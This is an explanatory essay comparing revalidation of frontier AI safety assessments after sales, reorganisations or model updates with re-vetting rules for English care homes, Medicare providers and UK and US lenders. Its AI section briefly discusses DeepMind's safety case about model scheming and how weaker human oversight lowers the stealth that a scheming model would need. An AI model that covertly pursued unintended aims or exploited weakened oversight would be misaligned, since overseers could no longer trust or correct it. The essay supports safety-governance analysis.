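# Whether AI safety assessments should be redone after a change of owner, management or model

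## What a safety assessment covers and how a change can invalidate it

A safety assessment is a documented judgement that a model's risks are acceptable under stated safeguards and with a stated operator. The companies that build the most capable models usually make one before a release. They test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon or break into a network, describe the protections around it, and argue that the remaining risk is tolerable. They record all this in a model report, often called a system card or model card. A company's safety framework is its published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from any of its models. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act, covers both documents. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a developer defines in the framework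 how much risk it will accept, and justifies in the model report why a particular model falls within that limit.

A safety assessment describes one model at one company at one time. If someone buys the company, the head of safety leaves, or engineers retrain the model, readers have to decide how much of the old report to believe. Revalidation means checking, after a change or a set time, whether an earlier assessment still holds, and redoing the parts that do not. The event or date that makes revalidation due is called a trigger.

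### The four supports

An assessment depends on the model, the safeguards, the organisation and the expected use. The relevant features of the model are its capabilities (what it can do) and its tendencies (what it does unprompted). Safeguards are protections such as filters that block dangerous requests. The organisation runs and pays for those safeguards and decides on releases. Expected use covers who will work with the model, with which tools and for what purpose. Developers who follow the EU Code already have to examine much of this because, according to CSET, the Code counts a model's capabilities, its tendencies and the degree of human oversight as sources of risk.

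Take an invented developer, Larkfield, and an invented model, Heron. A very short model report might read like this.

| Sentence in the report | Support it depends on |
|---|---|
| With its filter off, Heron gave our testers useful help on three of twelve laboratory tasks. | Model (capability) |
| In 400 test runs it never hid its actions from us. | Model (tendency) |
| A filter blocks requests about dangerous pathogens; it stopped 98% of our test attacks. | Safeguards |
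| Nine analysts review flagged accounts within a day, and the head of safety can stop a release. | Organisation |
| Customers reach Heron only through our website, and it cannot operate laboratory equipment. | Expected use |
| We judge the risk acceptable. | All four |

Most readers want only the last sentence, and it is the one that nobody can test directly.

Real assessments seldom separate claims about the model cleanly from claims about the organisation. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use) for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026)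 found that this argument also relies on a premise about the organisation. Google reasoned that ordinary oversight of employees stops all but the most skilled saboteurs, so an AI under comparable oversight would need to be as stealthy as the best humans to cause such harm. If the oversight weakens, the AI would need less stealth, and the same test scores become weaker evidence that the model is safe.

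The reviewers also could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or included its memory, tools and guardrails. They did not know whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. If a developer leaves such terms undefined, nobody can tell later whether a change has invalidated the assessment. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which the developer should record what is inside the assured system, what counts as its environment, what is out of scope, and how the system can change during the period that the safety claim covers.

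### What a sale, a reorganisation or an update disturbs

Suppose a larger company buys all of Larkfield's shares. This is a change of control, meaning that a different company can now direct the organisation. The next morning, Heron's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and its filter are the same, but the new owner can set the budget and decide on releases. If it cuts the nine analysts to two, the sentence about one-day reviews becomes false. If it builds Heron into a product for automated laboratories, the sentence about laboratory equipment also becomes false. A sale is an awkward trigger for reassessment because, although it is easy to date, the decisions that matter for safety may come months later or not at all, and the owner may never announce them.

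A reorganisation can invalidate an assessment even when the owner stays the same and nobody means harm. Suppose Larkfield merges its safety team into its product group, and the engineer who kept the filter up to date against new attacks moves to other work. The filter still runs, but the 98% figure was measured against last spring's attacks, and attackers have learned new methods since then.

An update alters the model, so the old test results describe a model that customers no longer use. It can also weaken a safeguard, such as a filter that engineers tuned to the older model's answers, and it changes the expected use if it adds new tools. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists retraining, refreshed data, new tools and changes to scaffolding (the software that lets a model work in steps) among the modifications that can each invalidate fixed evidence.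 Many of these changes are presumably harmless, but someone has to check each one to confirm that.

### Assessing a model and assessing an organisation

A safety assessment can test what a model's weights do under given conditions, or it can examine whether the company would notice a danger and whether anyone there has the authority and the money to act on it. Capability results still apply to the same weights after a sale, but findings about the seller's safety team are of little use to the buyer if the team has left.

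Barrett and colleagues argue that product tests alone cannot justify deploying a system capable of severe harm. They point out that aviation, nuclear power and medical devices all require evidence about processes and organisations as well. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) distinguishes three layers, which are the model, the technical and organisational systems around it, and governance, meaning who holds decision rights and how concerns reach those people. It compares the layers partly by how fast the assurance from each degrades.

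The clearest example of assessing companies comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR staff access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to recur at intervals, whether or not a company had released anything. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) calls this a much more promising way to assess risks from models with unintended aims than the usual practice of assessing a single model when it goes public. METR is not neutral about its own method, but regular assessments of a company could catch the loss of a safety team between releases, which a test at the next launch might miss.

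A company can also change its rules in ways that no test of its existing models would detect. For example, in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which rates companies from the outside, the Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse its retreat from earlier commitments to pause development.

### The possible responses, from nothing to prior approval

When a change does occur, there are more options than a new assessment or none.

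| Response | What happens | Whose agreement it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | The old assessment stands | Nobody's |
| Notification | The developer tells a regulator of the change | Nobody's, though the regulator may ask questions |
| Self-certification | The developer checks, and declares that the assessment still holds | The developer's own |
| Scoped review | Assessors redo the parts that the change could have affected | The assessors' |
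| Full review | Assessors redo the whole | The assessors' |
| Prior approval | The change waits for a regulator's consent | The regulator's |

The order is roughly by burden. Prior approval is among the most burdensome because it can stop a change. It determines who decides and when, but not how much anyone re-examines, so a regulator could consent after a full review or after reading two pages.

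The middle rows differ considerably in how much work they require. Barrett and colleagues had six people review Google's safety case for about a day a week over three months. Those four person-months produced one round of comments on one published argument, and the steps they list include no new tests of the model. For new tests, *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) reports that the EU Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with a model before release. A scoped review of Larkfield's reorganisation would be far smaller. Assessors would run fresh attacks against the filter and find out who now maintains it, but would not repeat the twelve laboratory tasks. After an update, assessors can compare the new version with the old one and ask only whether it is at least as safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* includes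 this shortcut among its patterns, and the EU Code allows it in some form.

### Who assesses AI developers today

Developers mostly carry out safety assessments themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published frameworks, nine of which specified when or how often they would run evaluations. These frameworks began as voluntary promises, but some are now legally binding. California's SB 53 covers frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. If such a developer also has annual revenue above $500 million, it must publish a framework and follow it, or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, as Kodama and Chen summarise the statute. It must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models,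 though it still makes the safety judgements itself.

Outside evaluators can check that judgement and may disagree with it. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. In the original version of its review of that section, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. An assessment can be weak when the company signs it, before any sale or reorganisation, and revalidating it later would then preserve little of value.

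These evaluators work largely by invitation. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced employee-like access for a METR team. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They did not get access to customer data or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, while evaluators on its lowest tier of access need approval to publish at all. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the company's assessors. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the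 safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The companies also choose who examines them, which concerned experts in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*, but it relies on the companies for access. Any participant in its 2026 pilot could have withdrawn without the public learning of it. Six companies pledged in a White House document to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but that document is also voluntary, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

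Public bodies have more legal authority in Europe. Companies must comply with the AI Act, though signing the EU Code is optional. Signatories commit to using independent evaluators for most new frontier models. Under the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission gained the power to demand information, access models and order recalls on 2 August 2026. Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute, with which METR is partnering, provide technical expertise. Audits of whole AI companies, with common standards and independence rules like those in financial auditing, are still being developed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for such audits and calls for continuous verification that keeps up as systems change.

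### Should an assessment lapse or stand?

Some people argue that an assessment should lapse when the conditions it relies on change, because its finding applies only under those conditions. Larkfield showed, at most, that Heron's risk was acceptable with nine analysts, a working filter and no laboratory equipment, not that Heron was safe in anyone's hands. They add that evidence of trouble may reach outsiders late, or only after someone has been hurt.

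Others hold that an assessment should stand until there is evidence against it. Developers make changes constantly, so an assessment that lapsed with every change would rarely be in force, and safety staff would spend time on paperwork instead of safeguards. Repeating the tests may not teach much either. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the specific settings of a test, though this also weakens the original assessment. Google's practice is close to this view. It reviews its safety framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework's adequacy has been "materially undermined", a phrase quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). If a model stays below Google's alert threshold for a dangerous capability,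 the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular test will too. Barrett and colleagues are uncomfortable with that assumption, because some of these capabilities make a product more useful and the developer is working to increase them.

Whether it is safe to wait for evidence before redoing an assessment depends largely on who would notice that one of its supports had failed. If an incident report or an embedded evaluator would reveal the failure within days, waiting does little harm. But if knowledge of it would stay inside the company, the evidence may never arrive, and an assessment that stands until disproved could stand indefinitely. Barrett and colleagues propose that the developer commit itself in advance by stating in the safety case what observed behaviour would invalidate it. Larkfield could extend the idea to the assessment's other supports by declaring its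 report void if the number of analysts falls below six or the filter stops fewer than 95% of new attacks.

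## How care regulators re-vet a service that changes hands

Care homes change hands often enough that regulators have written detailed rules about it. Before a company can run a home in England, the care regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), must judge it fit to do so and register it. CQC later inspects the home and publishes a rating, from outstanding to inadequate. If another company takes over the business, it must get its own registration, but the old rating stays on CQC's website until the next inspection.

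### A care home sale, step by step

Suppose a company called Ashdown sells its only care home to another company, Brightwater. The deal is an asset sale, so Brightwater buys the building, the equipment and the goodwill, but not Ashdown itself.

The two companies can sign a binding contract early and delay completion, the day the home passes to Brightwater, until CQC has approved the buyer. As Kent explains in *Buying or selling a care business*, a guide from the law firm Stephens Scown, either side can then pull out only in a few agreed cases, such as the building burning down. Another law firm, RWK Goodman, advises the seller in its checklist *Sale and Purchase Process for Asset Deals in Care* (2025) to make sure the approval has arrived before completing.

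If Brightwater has never run a care service, it applies to register as a provider, gives Ashdown's CQC number and uploads a form for its sector with supporting documents. If it already runs other homes, it asks CQC to add this one to its registration, and sends an insurance form and an updated statement of purpose, which describes what the service does, where and for whom. According to RWK Goodman's *What does CQC registration look like in 2026?*, CQC has returned and rejected incomplete or inaccurate care home applications since 9 February 2026, and the applicant may lose its place in the queue.

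At about the same time, Ashdown applies to cancel its registration because it is selling its only home. On the form for this, *Business sale and transfer*, CQC asks who the buyer is. CQC then links the two applications and assesses them together.

CQC checks that Ashdown is still caring for residents, that the home is staying where it is, and that nobody will provide care unregistered during the handover. It also assesses Brightwater. Under the rules in CQC's *What is registration?*, an applicant must show that it is fit and that it complies with the care regulations. Since 2015, organisations have also had to meet a fit and proper person requirement for their directors. Inspectors visit the site and interview the manager and the "nominated individual", a senior person who supervises how the company manages its care and speaks for it to CQC.

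The home's manager also holds a registration, separate from the company's. If she stays, she can use a shorter form, CQC's *Application to continue registration as a manager under a new provider* (2023). She confirms that she will manage the same activities at the same home, asks for any existing conditions to carry over, and declares any investigation by a professional body or safeguarding team. She also confirms that her criminal record certificate and employment history are still available, but does not send them. The review is limited in scope because only her employer has changed. If Brightwater brings in someone new, that person needs to make a full application and satisfy CQC that they are fit for the role. Running the home with no registered manager is an offence unless the company has a reasonable excuse.

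Once CQC has finished its assessment, Brightwater can ask for a "position statement", a letter in which CQC says it does not expect to refuse the application or attach unusual conditions. This gives the buyer enough confidence to complete the purchase. CQC may still change its mind if it receives worrying information, and may reassess the application if the sale is badly delayed. CQC completes the registration only after lawyers for both companies confirm, on the day of the sale, that it has gone through. If CQC intends to refuse, it gives its reasons and the applicant has 28 days to respond. The applicant can appeal to a tribunal against a final refusal. Because running the home unregistered is a criminal offence, the buyer in effect needs CQC's approval before taking over.

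CQC does turn applicants away. In the six months to April 2026 it received 3,053 applications from new homecare providers, which send carers to people's own homes. Townson reports in *Unseen & Unrated* (2026), an analysis for the Homecare Association, that CQC rejected 67% of these applications at the initial completeness check and refused 83% of those it went on to assess. She estimates that about 174 succeeded, fewer than 6%. These figures cover only new homecare businesses, and a company buying an existing care home may fare quite differently.

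Townson also describes how some providers get around the check on managers by hiring an experienced consultant as registered manager purely to get through registration. The consultant leaves as soon as it is granted. The provider must then report the departure and find a successor who can pass the same check, but CQC has already registered the company partly on the basis of a manager who never intended to stay.

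### Why a sale of shares needs no new registration

Brightwater could have bought Ashdown's shares instead. The residents would have noticed no difference, and Brightwater would have had just as much control over the home, but it would not have needed to register.

CQC registers the legal entity that is directly responsible for providing the care, not parent companies that provide no care themselves or the people who control an organisation. After a share sale Ashdown is still the legal entity running the home, so its registration stands. CQC's registration guidance does not state this explicitly, but advisers to the industry do. In *Care homes*, an article for the accountancy firm Grant Thornton, Smith writes that the registration does not have to change where only shares are sold and the company continues.

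Kent advises that the seller, or sometimes the buyer, must notify CQC of the new ownership, usually once the deal is complete. The legal duty to notify looks narrower. The events listed in CQC's *Regulation 15* include a new director, a new nominated individual, a change of company name and the appointment of a liquidator, but not a change of shareholder. Most buyers probably appoint their own directors and so have a change to report, but a buyer that kept the existing board could apparently take control of a chain of homes without any of the listed events occurring.

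The rule also requires vetting when nothing about the care has changed. If a sole trader turns her business into a limited company and runs the home exactly as before, the company is a new legal entity and must register as a new provider, so CQC vets her again. CQC does not vet an investment fund that buys the shares of a company with forty homes.

CQC is aware of the problem and says, in guidance last updated in July 2025, that it is looking to register all the parts of an organisation that direct or control care. Lending regulators already require prior approval of new controllers. The purchase of Larkfield in the previous section was also a share sale, so a rule like CQC's would not have covered it.

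### What happens to the old rating

A new registration creates a new entry on CQC's website, and until 2019 that entry started blank. The old rating stayed on the previous owner's archived page, and CQC linked the two pages if it had established that they were for the same service. A home rated inadequate could therefore lose that rating from its own page by being sold, or just by changing its legal form.

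For registrations completed from 1 April 2019, the old rating and report appear on the new owner's page, as CQC's *Continuing regulatory history* sets out. CQC notes there that the service has changed hands and that the previous provider earned the rating. If CQC had never inspected the home, the new owner inherits no rating or report. If several homes merge into one and their ratings differ, CQC will normally carry over the lowest, so that people choosing care can see past concerns.

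CQC says the policy lets the public see a home's record, helps good homes keep their place in web searches, and stops poor ratings from disappearing. It argues that a buyer knows the home's history and takes on responsibility for fixing whatever the last inspection found. It also says the history lets it plan the next inspection according to risk, based on the last assessment and the type of change.

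The new owner cannot make full use of the inherited rating. CQC's *Continuation of regulatory history*, updated in February 2026, says that CQC cannot combine the previous owner's ratings with new ones to produce an overall rating. So if inspectors rate only part of the service at Brightwater's home, they cannot use Ashdown's ratings for the rest. Brightwater has no legal duty to display the inherited rating at the home. CQC encourages it to do so, but Brightwater must then make clear that the rating belonged to the previous owner.

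This seems a sensible compromise for a short period. The old owner's rating is still of some use to a family, since the building and probably most of the staff are the same, and with the label they can discount it as they see fit. But the period may not be short. CQC's guidance sets no date by which inspectors must visit after a sale, and they are far behind on inspections in general. *Five thousand care homes uninspected for five years, analysis reveals* (Eichler, 2026) reports that by 1 March 2026, 5,429 of England's 13,475 registered care homes had gone without a full inspection since February 2021. Those figures cover all homes, not just the ones that changed hands, but a family looking at a home today could easily be reading about the care that a different company gave five years ago.

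CQC has suggested that it would like to give new providers a quality rating at registration. Townson objects that registration tests only whether a provider is likely to be capable, and that a provider that has not delivered care has no quality to rate. She would label any such judgement provisional and replace it with a first proper rating within twelve months. The same deadline would suit inherited ratings equally well.

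### Delays, and contracts that lapse

Making a sale wait for the regulator can hold it up for months when the regulator is slow. Kent estimates that adding a home to an existing registration takes roughly 16 to 20 weeks, and a new company should expect a few weeks more. Delays were often longer in 2024, after CQC moved to a new online portal that did not work well. Smith saw registrations take many months and sales stall after the parties had signed. At the end of March 2024, 54% of pending applications were more than ten weeks old, up from 22% a year earlier. Between a quarter and a third of callers to CQC's helpline gave up or were cut off before anyone answered.

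The queue has since shrunk. CQC's *Quarterly update* (2026), a letter to Parliament's health committee, reported that applications more than ten weeks old had fallen from 4,289 in May 2025 to 1,492 in February 2026. That count covers all registrations, not only sales. By May 2026 CQC was telling the Homecare Association that it had cleared the backlog. It had hired more registration inspectors, and its new policy of returning incomplete applications presumably also helped, since a returned application no longer counts as waiting.

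During a delay, the seller has to keep running the home because the sale procedure requires care to continue. Residents then depend on a company that has already agreed to leave the home and has little reason to spend money on it, so a slow check meant to protect them can also do them some harm.

Local councils, which pay for many residents' care, add a further step. Birmingham City Council ties each care contract to the home's CQC location number, and its *If you have or plan to change your Care Quality Commission registration* warns that any change producing a new number makes the contract invalid. Care homes and supported living services then have to apply for a new contract, while homecare firms on the council's framework agreement must talk to their commissioner in advance. A contract can become invalid even when a company only restructures or moves its registered office. Neighbouring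 Solihull Council's contracts require providers to tell it about changes of ownership.

Council contracts partly close the gap that share sales leave. Kent notes that they commonly contain a change of control clause, which requires the council's consent if somebody new takes over the company. Brightwater would then need the council's consent to buy all of Ashdown's shares, even though it would not have to ask CQC. This protection is patchy, because a home whose residents all pay their own fees may have no council contract.

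### Medicare and the 36-month rule

Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for older people, has the opposite default. Nursing homes and homecare agencies bill Medicare under a provider agreement, which passes automatically to the buyer when the business changes owner. The rule is section 489.18 of Title 42 of the federal regulations. eCFR's *Change of ownership or leasing* gives its text as of August 2026, with no amendment since 1994. eCFR's *Effect of change of ownership* shows the same rule for Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes.

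The buyer takes on the seller's obligations along with the agreement, including any "plan of correction" in which the seller promised to fix faults that inspectors had found. The seller must notify the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, while it is still negotiating, but the transfer can go ahead without a new inspection. As in England, the rule does not apply to a sale of shares, because a transfer of corporate stock does not count as a change of ownership.

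CMS is stricter with hospices and with home health agencies, which provide nursing and therapy in patients' homes. Under section 424.550 (eCFR, *Prohibitions on the sale or transfer of billing privileges*, as of June 2026), the agreement does not pass to the buyer if majority ownership changes within 36 months of the agency's first enrolment or its last such change. The buyer must enrol in Medicare as if the agency were new, and obtain either a state inspection or accreditation from an approved body. The rule expressly includes stock transfers. It originally covered only home health agencies. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says it was extended to hospices in January 2024, and *Medicare Provider And Supplier Enrollment Policy Updates* (Fortugno, 2025) notes a further extension to suppliers of medical equipment.

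The rule has four exceptions. It does not apply if the agency has filed two consecutive years of full cost reports since it enrolled or last changed hands, if the parent company reorganises internally, if the agency changes its legal form but keeps the same owners, or if an individual owner dies. The exception for cost reports suggests that CMS is worried about agencies being sold before Medicare has had time to see how they operate.

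The two systems differ most clearly when ownership and legal form come apart.

| What changes | Care home in England | US home health agency or hospice inside the 36 months, with no cost-report exception |
|---|---|---|
| Another company buys the business | New registration, or an addition to the buyer's existing one | New enrolment and inspection |
| A buyer takes all the shares and the company continues | No new registration | New enrolment and inspection |
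| The same owners adopt a new legal form | New registration | No new enrolment |

In the US, CMS's rule applies when the owner changes, whereas CQC's applies when the legal entity changes. The American rule is better designed for detecting when a new person takes charge. However, the eCFR defines a change in majority ownership as acquiring more than 50% of the *direct* ownership, which appears to exclude someone who buys a company further up the ownership chain.

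Owners have also found ways to hand over control without selling. A buyer can sign a management agreement, run the agency from the first day, and delay the formal purchase until the 36 months are over. The Legal 500's *CMS Finalizes Significant Changes To Medicare Provider Enrollment* (2026) explains that from early January 2027 CMS will be able to deny or revoke enrolment for this, and also where a buyer carries on under the old enrolment without reporting the sale. The same rules add clinical directors, heads of department and other clinical staff with managerial control to the "managing employees" whom providers must report.

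When a regulator treats a buyer as a new entrant, a freeze on new entrants can also shut out buyers. On 13 May 2026 CMS froze new enrolments of home health agencies and hospices nationwide because it suspected widespread fraud. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) exempted ordinary changes of ownership, but not sales that would require an initial enrolment. AGG's *CMS Enrollment Moratoria*, a law firm's note on the freeze, explains that if the 36-month rule applies and no exception does, CMS will deny the buyer's application, however fit the buyer is. In November CMS extended the freeze to 12 May 2027, according to The Legal 500's *CMS Extends Home Health And Hospice Moratoria, Expands Revocation Grounds* (2026).

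CMS says the freeze stopped an influx of new providers that was a key source of fraud. Home Health Care News' *CMS Extends Medicare Home Health, Hospice Moratorium* (2026) reports that some providers call it too broad and say it has blocked planned acquisitions by legitimate companies, including in places with little sign of fraud. For now, a rule designed to make buyers prove themselves is preventing some of them from doing so, which presumably affects some well-run agencies that need a new owner.

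### Does care get worse after a sale or a new manager?

Most of the research concerns American nursing homes, and much of it concerns purchases by private equity firms, which buy companies with investors' money and a lot of debt, usually intending to resell them within some years. In the best-known study, *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2024), Gupta, Howell and colleagues compared 1,674 homes before and after private equity firms bought them in 128 deals. Different patients may choose a home after a sale, so they used the distance between patients and homes to separate the effect of the owner from the effect of a change in patients. They estimated that private equity ownership raised the mortality of short-stay Medicare patients by about 11%, counting deaths up to 90 days after discharge. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also fell.

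*Association of Private Equity Investment in US Nursing Homes With the Quality and Cost of Care for Long-Stay Residents* (Braun, Jung and colleagues, 2021) compared 302 private equity homes with 9,562 other for-profit homes. Residents of the private equity homes had about 11% more emergency visits and about 9% more hospital admissions of the kind that good routine care can often prevent. But *Private Equity Ownership and Nursing Home Quality* (Huang and Bowblis, 2019), which used a similar distance method to study for-profit homes in Ohio between 2005 and 2010, found no loss of quality for long-stay residents. This result suggests that the harm is not universal, but it weakens the case against private equity only a little, because it covers one state over six years and the national studies draw on much more data.

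Sales to and from ordinary chains show a different pattern. Grabowski, Hirth and colleagues (2016) studied transactions between 1993 and 2010, and put their main finding in the title, *Low-Quality Nursing Homes Were More Likely Than Other Nursing Homes To Be Bought Or Sold By Chains*. They found that homes that changed hands had more faults than others both before and after the sale. They did not find that the sales made quality worse, but the new owners failed to fix the existing problems.

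The two findings suggest different remedies. If a home's faults usually survive a sale, the old inspection report remains informative, and CQC is right to keep it in view. If a new owner causes harm by cutting staff over the following months, the old report will be misleading, and a check on the buyer's fitness before the cuts may be too. An inspection some months after the sale would be more likely to detect the harm.

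The evidence on managers is thinner. Castle (2001), in *Administrator Turnover and Quality of Care in Nursing Homes*, found that, among 420 American nursing homes, those whose administrators left more often did worse on several measures, such as the share of residents with pressure ulcers. Losing a manager may well damage care, but managers also leave homes that are already failing, and we cannot distinguish these explanations from this kind of comparison.

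These studies measure what happens under a new owner or after a manager leaves. None tests the effect of re-vetting by comparing sales that a regulator examined closely with sales it approved with little scrutiny. The 36-month rule does not cover nursing homes, so Medicare did not require a new enrolment and inspection for the purchases that Gupta and colleagues studied, although some states review buyers under their own licensing laws. Their result shows that serious harm can follow a sale under fairly light federal checks, but not that heavier checks would have prevented it.

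A researcher could in principle run a better test by comparing how patients fared in hospices sold just before and just after the 36-month cutoff. A hospice sold 35 months after enrolling may need a new inspection, while a similar one sold at 37 months does not. The comparison would have to account for the exemption for hospices with two years of cost reports, and for sellers who wait until the 36 months are up. The management agreements that CMS is now trying to stop suggest that some sellers do wait.

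## How lending regulators vet new owners, managers and models

Lending regulators check owners, managers and credit models separately, and each check has its own trigger. In the UK, buyers need approval before taking a large stake in a lender, and senior managers need it before starting the job. When a bank changes its model for estimating whether borrowers will repay, regulators expect the bank itself to validate the model again.

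Suppose a company called Corran wants to buy a stake in a consumer lender called Penhallow (both are invented). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates Penhallow. If Penhallow were a bank, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, would supervise its finances and decide whether to approve new owners, after consulting the FCA.

### How a buyer gets approval

The rules for Corran are in *Part XII Control Over Authorised Persons* of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. Once Corran has decided to buy, it must send the regulator a written notice (a section 178 notice) before it acquires the shares. It can usually sign the contract first if completion depends on approval. But the FCA's guidance for buyers, *Prudential Assessment of Acquisitions and Increases in Control* (2024), warns that Corran may acquire control on signing if the contract already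 lets it vote the shares. A buyer therefore cannot safely take the votes first and buy the shares later, as some buyers of American hospices have done through management agreements.

The regulator has two working days to acknowledge a complete notice, and then 60 working days to assess it. It can pause the assessment once to ask for more information, normally for up to 20 working days, or up to 30 if the buyer is based abroad or lacks certain kinds of UK supervision. It then approves the purchase, approves it with conditions, or objects. The buyer can challenge an objection or a condition before a tribunal. If the regulator does not respond before the period ends, the purchase counts as approved. An approval lasts one year unless the regulator sets a different period, so Corran cannot get approval now and use it three years later.

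A buyer who completes the purchase without approval before the assessment period ends commits an offence and can be fined. A buyer who completes it despite the regulator's objection can be imprisoned for up to two years. The regulator can also suspend the shares' voting rights and, in some cases, ask a court to order their sale.

Until 2023, the regulator could generally attach conditions only to a purchase it would otherwise have opposed. According to the law firm Harper James, an Act that year widened the power, so the regulator can now also impose conditions that would advance its general objectives. The FCA gives the example of a buyer who faces unresolved legal proceedings. Conditions let a regulator allow a sale while keeping some control over the new owner, which is useful when the regulator is worried about what the owner may do later.

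### Which purchases need approval

A buyer of shares in a bank, an insurer or one of many investment firms needs approval on reaching 10% of the shares or votes, and again at 20%, 30% and 50%. According to the FCA, most consumer lenders have a single threshold of 20%. This lighter rule comes from *The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Controllers) (Exemption) Order 2009*. The threshold is 33% for credit firms with limited permission, such as some shops that offer credit as a sideline.

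Suppose Corran owns 15% of a firm, raises its stake to 25%, and a year later goes to 60%.

| Purchase | Bank | Most consumer lenders | Limited-permission credit firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 15% to 25% | Approval, because it crosses 20% | Approval, because it crosses 20% | No approval |
| From 25% to 60% | Approval, because it crosses 30% and 50% | No approval, because there is no further band | Approval, because it crosses 33% |

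Penhallow belongs in the middle column. The FCA would assess Corran when it became a large minority shareholder, but would have no new notice to assess when Corran took a majority. The depth of the first assessment depends partly on the size of the stake. The FCA may ask less about competence if a buyer will have little influence. It expects a business plan covering at least three years from a buyer who will hold 50% or more, so Corran could avoid producing one by buying in two steps.

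The FCA has some protection against this, as it says that owners must report changes that may affect their suitability and that it can object to an existing owner at any time. Both safeguards work less well than a threshold if nobody tells the FCA that the owner's plans have changed. A single band probably saves small lenders much paperwork, but it does not cover the purchase that gives Corran full control of the company.

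Someone whose stake is below the percentage threshold also needs approval if their shares or votes give them significant influence over the firm's management. The FCA considers factors such as a right to appoint a director, a veto over the business plan, or ownership of intellectual property that the firm uses. It also adds together the holdings of people who act in concert. For example, if two investors hold 9% and 2% of a bank's votes and agree that the one with 2% will not vote, the FCA treats each of them as controlling 11%.

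The rules also cover indirect owners. If Corran bought the holding company above Penhallow, it would still need approval, as would any company that controlled Corran. Because the test is who will be able to influence the firm, the lending rules cover the share sales that England's care regulator misses and the indirect purchases that Medicare's 36-month rule appears to miss.

### What the regulator examines

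Part XII lists six matters for the regulator to consider. The regulator examines the buyer's reputation and finances, and the reputation, knowledge, skills and experience of anyone who will direct the lender as a result of the purchase. It also considers whether the lender will still meet its financial and organisational requirements, whether regulators could supervise the group it is joining, and whether there are signs of money laundering or terrorist financing. It can object only on these grounds or because the information is incomplete. It must ignore the economic needs of the market, so it could not reject Corran on the ground that Britain already has enough lenders.

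The fit and proper test for owners is a broad check of their honesty, competence and finances, but its scope depends on the buyer. A company reorganising within its own group fills in a shorter form, and the FCA may look only at the effect of the new structure. If an approved owner moves into a higher ownership band, the FCA may assess only what has changed since its last assessment. It always checks integrity again, because something may have happened since then, but it can use its earlier findings to decide how much new evidence to request.

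The FCA asks for more information when a purchase looks riskier. A private equity or hedge fund taking 20% or more may have to describe how its earlier purchases of financial firms performed and what would change its plans for selling this one. A buyer borrowing heavily may have to show the loan agreements and evidence that it can repay. The nursing home studies on private equity give some reason to ask these questions, but the answers are forecasts, and an owner can change its mind after approval.

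### American banks and other lenders

The US Change in Bank Control Act of 1978 is similar. A person who wants control of a bank must normally give its federal regulator 60 days' written notice, and can go ahead if the regulator does not object within that period or an extension of it. Control means the power to direct the bank's management or to vote at least 25% of a class of its shares. Regulators also presume control at 10% in some cases, for example if nobody else holds a larger stake. They consider the buyer's finances, competence, experience and integrity, and the effects on competition and on the federal fund that insures deposits. A company usually needs approval under the Bank Holding Company Act instead.

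In the United States, someone who has already been cleared to control a bank can usually buy more shares without giving notice again. An owner going from 25% to 60% may therefore avoid a second review, much as Corran would at Penhallow. The owner of a British bank would face one for the same increase.

States license non-bank lenders, and no single federal approval covers the sale of one. The share of ownership that counts as a change of control varies by state, with 10% and 25% both common. Some states require consent before the sale, while others require advance notice or a new licence application. A lender operating across the country may therefore need to satisfy dozens of regulators about the same buyer, and the slowest can delay the whole deal. Each state can decide for itself, but much of the work is probably repeated.

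### Approving senior managers

If Corran wants to replace Penhallow's chief executive, the FCA has to approve the new one separately. This check is part of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and now covers most authorised financial firms. As the National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) explains, the regulator must approve people in the most senior roles before they start. For other roles that could cause significant harm, firms themselves certify every year that staff are fit and proper. Basic rules of conduct apply to almost everyone at a firm.

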